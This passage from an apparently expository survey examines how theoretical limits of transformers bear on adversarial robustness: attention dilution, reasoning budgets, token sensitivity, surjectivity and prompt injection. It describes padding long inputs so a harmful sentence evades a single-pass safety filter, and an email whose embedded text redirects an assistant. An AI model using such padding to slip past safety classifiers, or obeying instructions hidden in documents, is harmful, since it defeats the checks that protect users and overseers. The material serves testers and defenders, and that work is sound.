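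Focusing attention doesn't help with parity either, because every bit counts equally. In Chiang and Cholak's parity network, scaling replaces $c$ with $c \log n$ in the formula for the final number. Since $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, that number still shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. Sparse attention brings a head closer to hard attention, for which parity is impossible at all lengths. A design that takes more steps without writing them down would be a better remedy. Tomlinson and colleagues suggest looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly.

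### Where one pass still decides

Many systems never write reasoning. A classifier, such as a spam filter or a model that screens requests to a chatbot, usually reads the text once and returns a probability. An embedding model turns a document into a single vector so a search engine can compare it with others. Users and developers also switch reasoning off to save time and money.

These systems have all the limits of a single pass, and attackers can often choose the length of what they read. One harmful sentence in a very long message could have too little effect on a filter's score to trigger it, and a contract with one altered word could get almost the same vector as the original. If such a filter guards a reasoning model, the attacker only needs to get past the filter, however well the larger model reasons. The developer can split long texts into pieces and check each one, but this causes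 more false alarms.

### Using up the reasoning budget

Models that reason usually have a limit on how much they can write. If a task needs a number of steps proportional to $n$, any fixed limit will be too low once $n$ is large enough. Tomlinson and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-5.2 to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the number matching and path tasks, 50 and 100 words weren't enough for the larger problems, but 200 words gave nearly perfect accuracy up to size 101.

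A tester can use this to predict the input size at which failures begin, which most of the theorems don't allow. The estimate is the token budget divided by the number of tokens the model writes per item. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 80 to 90 tokens per item on majority and has a maximum budget of 32,768, so it should run out at around 400 items if its token use keeps growing at the same rate. Unlike a bound with an unknown constant, this estimate needs only a few measurements on small inputs.

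Long inputs also add more work for the defender than for the attacker. To make an input ten times as long, the attacker only has to generate more filler. The model then has to write about ten times as many tokens, and each attends to about ten times as much text, so the work in the attention layers grows about a hundredfold.

What the attacker gains depends on how the system handles an unfinished answer. If the system accepts the item, anyone can get harmful content through by making it long enough. If it rejects the item, an attacker who can add text to other people's documents can get those documents rejected too. If it falls back on a quick answer, the decision again depends on a single forward pass over an input that the attacker has made long.

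## Which adversarial failures do these limits not explain?

Many well-known attacks work on short inputs. An attacker swaps a word for a synonym, adds an irrelevant sentence, or appends a meaningless string found by a search program. These are instability failures because the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not. Dilution and continuity limit how far one changed token can move the output, so at first they seem to rule these attacks out.

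### Why one word can still change the answer

The bounds apply to inputs much longer than an ordinary prompt. A one-token word in a 20-token sentence is 5% of the input, and a 20-token string appended to a 60-token prompt is a quarter of the resulting input. Kövér and colleagues likewise warn that the failures their theorem predicts may not appear in tests at moderate lengths.

An attacker also picks tokens for their effect. In a prompt of 200 tokens, a token whose score exceeds all the others by 10 gets 99% of a head's attention, although in a long enough prompt the other tokens would together get most of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a search program can choose from about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens.

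Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, proved that changing a single word can have a large effect on the output of an attention layer with random weights. They let one word's vector change by at most the length of a typical word vector, and bounded the largest relative change this can cause in a layer's output. In a fully connected layer, that largest change shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a text of $n$ words. In an attention layer, it stays above a positive constant if $n is small enough compared with the number of dimensions $d$ of the word vectors.

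The proof uses a direction that lines up with the vectors of a fixed share of the words. A replacement word chosen to match that direction gets very high attention scores from those words, so nearly all their attention goes to it. There are two such replacements that are far apart, so at least one must move the output a long way.

This does not contradict Hahn's $1/n$ bound, which assumes a fixed ceiling on attention scores. Here, the highest score grows with $d$, and $d$ grows faster than $n$. If $d$ stays fixed, a long enough text will dilute the attention even this word receives.

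The theorem covers one untrained layer, and the vector it gives need not belong to any real word. It applies only to texts of at most some constant times $d/\log^4 d$ words, and the constant is unknown. For BERT-Base, with $d = 768$, that expression is only about 0.4, so the theorem doesn't establish that the effect occurs at realistic lengths. Bombari and Mondelli rely on simulations with BERT's word vectors to show this.

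Trained models also depend heavily on a few tokens. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured how strongly the outputs of GPT-2, Gemma 2B and RoBERTa respond to small changes in each token of a 256-token input. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they had at least half of it. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, although every token had some effect.

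Attention weights alone may not reveal which tokens affect a model's output. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers redirected a model's attention to entirely different words with almost no change in its prediction. A tester should therefore change each token and measure how the output responds.

Continuity allows instability even on very long inputs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one text and "no" to another of the same length. If we change the first text into the second, one token at a time, some single change must flip the answer. If the texts are long enough and have the same last token, continuity implies only that the model must be nearly undecided when the answer flips. If changing one token in 100,000 takes a model from 95% "yes" to 95% "no", the text is still too short for the theorem to be useful.

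### Does low sensitivity make models more robust?

Transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, which should help when an input contains random errors. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity on images and text by adding random noise to one token or image patch at a time and counting how often the model's label changed. On small photographs, the noise changed a transformer's label for 0.5% of patches, compared with 8% and 37% for two convolutional networks that fitted the training data about equally well.

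When models judged whether two questions mean the same thing, noise in one token changed the answer 3% of the time for RoBERTa, a transformer, and 9% of the time for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) had already found a similar difference on bit strings.

Vasudeva and colleagues tested image models on 14 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and simulated weather. The transformers, which were less sensitive than the convolutional networks, were also more accurate on almost all of them. Training a transformer to be even less sensitive further improved its accuracy on corrupted images, mainly those with noise or blur, but some of that improvement is unsurprising because the training used noisy images.

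None of these corruptions was designed to fool the model. For random errors, a simple bound applies, which Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, use to explain why transformers tolerate noise. If each bit of a random string $x$ flips with probability $p$, giving a string $z$, then

$$\Pr[f(x) \neq f(z)] \;\leq\; p \cdot as_n(f),$$

where $as_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity of the function $f$ that the model has learned. Suppose a model should compute the majority of 1,000 bits but has instead learned FIRST, which has an average sensitivity of 1. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, about ten bits flip, but the model's answer changes only 1% of the time. An attacker who flips just the first bit changes it every time, and the correct answer almost never changes.

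RoBERTa's 3% is less reassuring for the same reason. At that rate, a 30-token pair of questions has, on average, 0.9 tokens whose corruption changes the answer. An attacker who tries every token could succeed on up to 90% of such pairs, or on fewer if some pairs contain several vulnerable tokens.

A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a model to learn the wrong function. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits, but computed the labels from the original strings. The transformers did well when the label was the majority of three or five of the bits. When the label was a randomly chosen function of a few bits, they typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy strings but made errors on clean ones.

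To see why, suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 25% chance of flipping. When the model sees 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is $0.75^3$, or 42%, so the best guess is 0 for every input. This constant function has no sensitivity, and a model that learns it gets every clean 111 wrong. The best function for noisy data is usually less sensitive than the true one, and transformers are also biased toward less sensitive functions.

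Low sensitivity therefore protects against random errors more than against errors an adversary chooses, and it can cause invariance failures. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* also cautions that a bias toward low sensitivity may not be an advantage on real tasks.

### Methods that work only on typical inputs

A model may fail at a task well within its theoretical limits because it has learned a method that works only on common inputs. If the training examples are strings of 100 fair coin tosses, more than 99.8% of them will contain between 35 and 65 heads. A method that fails only outside that range makes few errors in training, so training does little to correct it.

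A one-layer transformer trained to return the largest number in a list can fail when a smaller number is repeated. Its attention head copies numbers to the output and gives larger ones more weight, but the weights of repeated numbers add up. If each increase of 1 in value multiplies a token's weight by 2.7, then in the list 62, 62, 62, 63, the three 62s have a total weight of 3 against 2.7 for the 63, and the network outputs 62.

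If the network always picks the number with the most total weight, it makes such an error on only about one in 2,400 random lists of ten numbers between 1 and 63, so random tests would rarely find one.

A network with the same architecture would be right on every list of up to 149 numbers if each step multiplied the weight by 148. Dilution would still matter for longer lists, but it does not force an error on a list of four.

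We could prove that a network is right on a set of typical inputs, then calculate what fraction of inputs lie outside the set. This is often easier than proving that the network is always right, and if the fraction is small, the proof guarantees a low error rate on random inputs. It does not protect against an attacker, who can choose inputs from outside the set. Testers should therefore try such inputs too, starting with those just beyond the set's boundary.

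Shortcuts of this kind may explain why some attacks on language models work. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), small changes to a reasoning problem can greatly affect how well models solve it, often because the models have learned misleading correlations. For example, a model that has mostly seen arithmetic problems in which every number matters may learn to use every number in a problem. An irrelevant sentence with a number in it would then lead the model to a wrong answer, even if it could do the arithmetic perfectly.

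More varied training should correct such a shortcut, but perhaps only in the variants that appear in training, as happened with KataGo's rings.

### Is there an input for every output?

Most of the theorems so far describe things that transformers can't do, but *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves something about what they can produce. It shows that GPT-type transformers are almost always surjective, which means that for any output vectors, some input vectors produce them. "Almost always" means for all settings of the weights except a set with zero volume, so a trained transformer is very likely to be surjective.

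The reason is the direct path that carries each vector around a layer's calculations. In GPT-style models, layer normalisation (LN) comes before those calculations, so each step has the form

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Normalised vectors have a limited length, so $f$ can add only a limited amount, however large $x$ is. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, suppose $f$ adds or subtracts at most 5 and we want an output of 100. An input of 94 gives at most 99, and an input of 106 gives at least 101. Since the output changes continuously, some input between them gives exactly 100.

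For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. For a desired output $y$, they apply the theorem to the map $x \mapsto y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ on a large enough ball. A fixed point satisfies $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) = y$, so it is an input that produces $y$. If every step can produce every output, so can the whole stack. Softmax attention without the direct path lacks this property.

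Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the result on GPT-2. They found input vectors for which its final layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published long after the model was trained. They conclude that reproducing a copyrighted sentence does not always prove that a model was trained on it.

A person typing a prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens, which are very unlikely to include the ones the theorem requires. The demonstration also read the whole sentence from all positions at once, while a chatbot produces one token at a time and adds each one to the input.

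Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a model is not surjective when its output vector becomes its next input. The second output is then the first plus a limited change, so no input can produce two outputs that are very far apart. So Meyer and colleagues can be right that no prompt produces certain long texts, since they count the texts a limited-precision model can generate one token at a time.

Even where the theorem applies, surjectivity is only weak evidence of a vulnerability. A program that repeats whatever it receives is also surjective. The theorem does not show that the input needed for a given output is close to a harmless one, or that anyone could find it. An attacker who wants a particular text must already know it, so the result does not mean that a model will reveal dangerous information.

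Jiang and Haghtalab consider robots a greater concern, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm. They prove that one common type of robot controller will produce almost any sequence of actions if given the right sequence of input vectors. But a camera can't produce every possible vector either. They see the theorem as further evidence that developers should not rely on safety training alone and may also need to filter outputs. The advice is sensible, but existing attacks support it better than the theorem does.

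### Are instructions just more data?

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as a single sequence of tokens. If the parts aren't labelled, some errors are unavoidable. Suppose an assistant's software joins the instruction "Summarise this email." to an email that reads "Then reply yes." If the developer had written both sentences as the instruction and the email had been empty, the model would have received the same tokens. It should reply "yes" only in the second case, but it can't respond differently to identical inputs, however well developers train it.

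Developers can remove this ambiguity by separating the parts with special markers that users can't type. The two inputs then differ, but Young (2025) argues in *Token Democracy* that the architecture prevents the model from reliably acting on the difference. Every token passes through the same layers and weights, and no part of the network makes an instruction binding. Any priority that instructions have is learned, and later text competes with them for the same attention. The developer has to protect against every possible input because an attacker needs only one that works.

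Some proofs support part of this argument. Enough extra text can dilute an instruction, and Yona and colleagues proved this for the case where the extra text is one token repeated many times. In *Logicbreaks*, a network that follows rules correctly on normal inputs breaks a rule when an attacker appends a suitable vector.

Young's central claim goes much further, but it lacks a proof. Young calls it a theorem, then supports it with an argument headed "Conjecture" and states that this is not a formal proof. The claim is that for any behaviour $B$ and safety instruction $p$, some input $n'$ satisfies

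$$P(B \mid n') > P(B \mid p, n)$$

for some harmless request $n$. But the safety instruction appears only on the right-hand side. The inequality compares a model that has the instruction with one that doesn't, and an attacker usually can't delete the developer's instructions. A request for $B$ would often satisfy it simply because nothing tells the model to refuse. To show that an attacker can override the instruction, Young would need to prove a claim about $P(B \mid p, n')$.

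Young also relies on the fact that transformers can approximate a vast range of functions. This expressivity describes what transformers can compute across different choices of weights, but an attacker faces a model whose weights are fixed. Expressivity may even help the developer, because some of those functions always follow a marked instruction.

For example, suppose the developer's section contains a special token that users can't type and that means "always answer no". A first-layer head at a fixed last token can give the special token a score 20 higher than any other token's. Among a million tokens, the special token then gets at least 99.8% of the head's attention, whatever the user writes, and later layers can turn this signal into a "no". A transformer can therefore enforce a simple rule, but a rule such as "refuse harmful requests" is much harder to specify because no short program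 can decide which requests are harmful.

Young's phrase "one token, one vote" is also misleading. The same rules apply to every token, but attention weights tokens very differently, and Haris and colleagues found that a handful have most of the influence. Young reports no new experiments and concedes that the argument shows that attackers could override instructions, not that they inevitably will.

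Young recommends new architectures, such as a separate channel for instructions or a component outside the network that can block the network's output. A smaller change would be to add a vector to each token that marks its source as the developer, the user or a document, much as positional encoding marks its position. The software would set this vector, so an attacker could not forge it by typing text. The model would still have to learn to use the vector. To test whether it does, developers could train two otherwise identical models, one with these vectors and one without, and compare how often each follows instructions hidden in documents.
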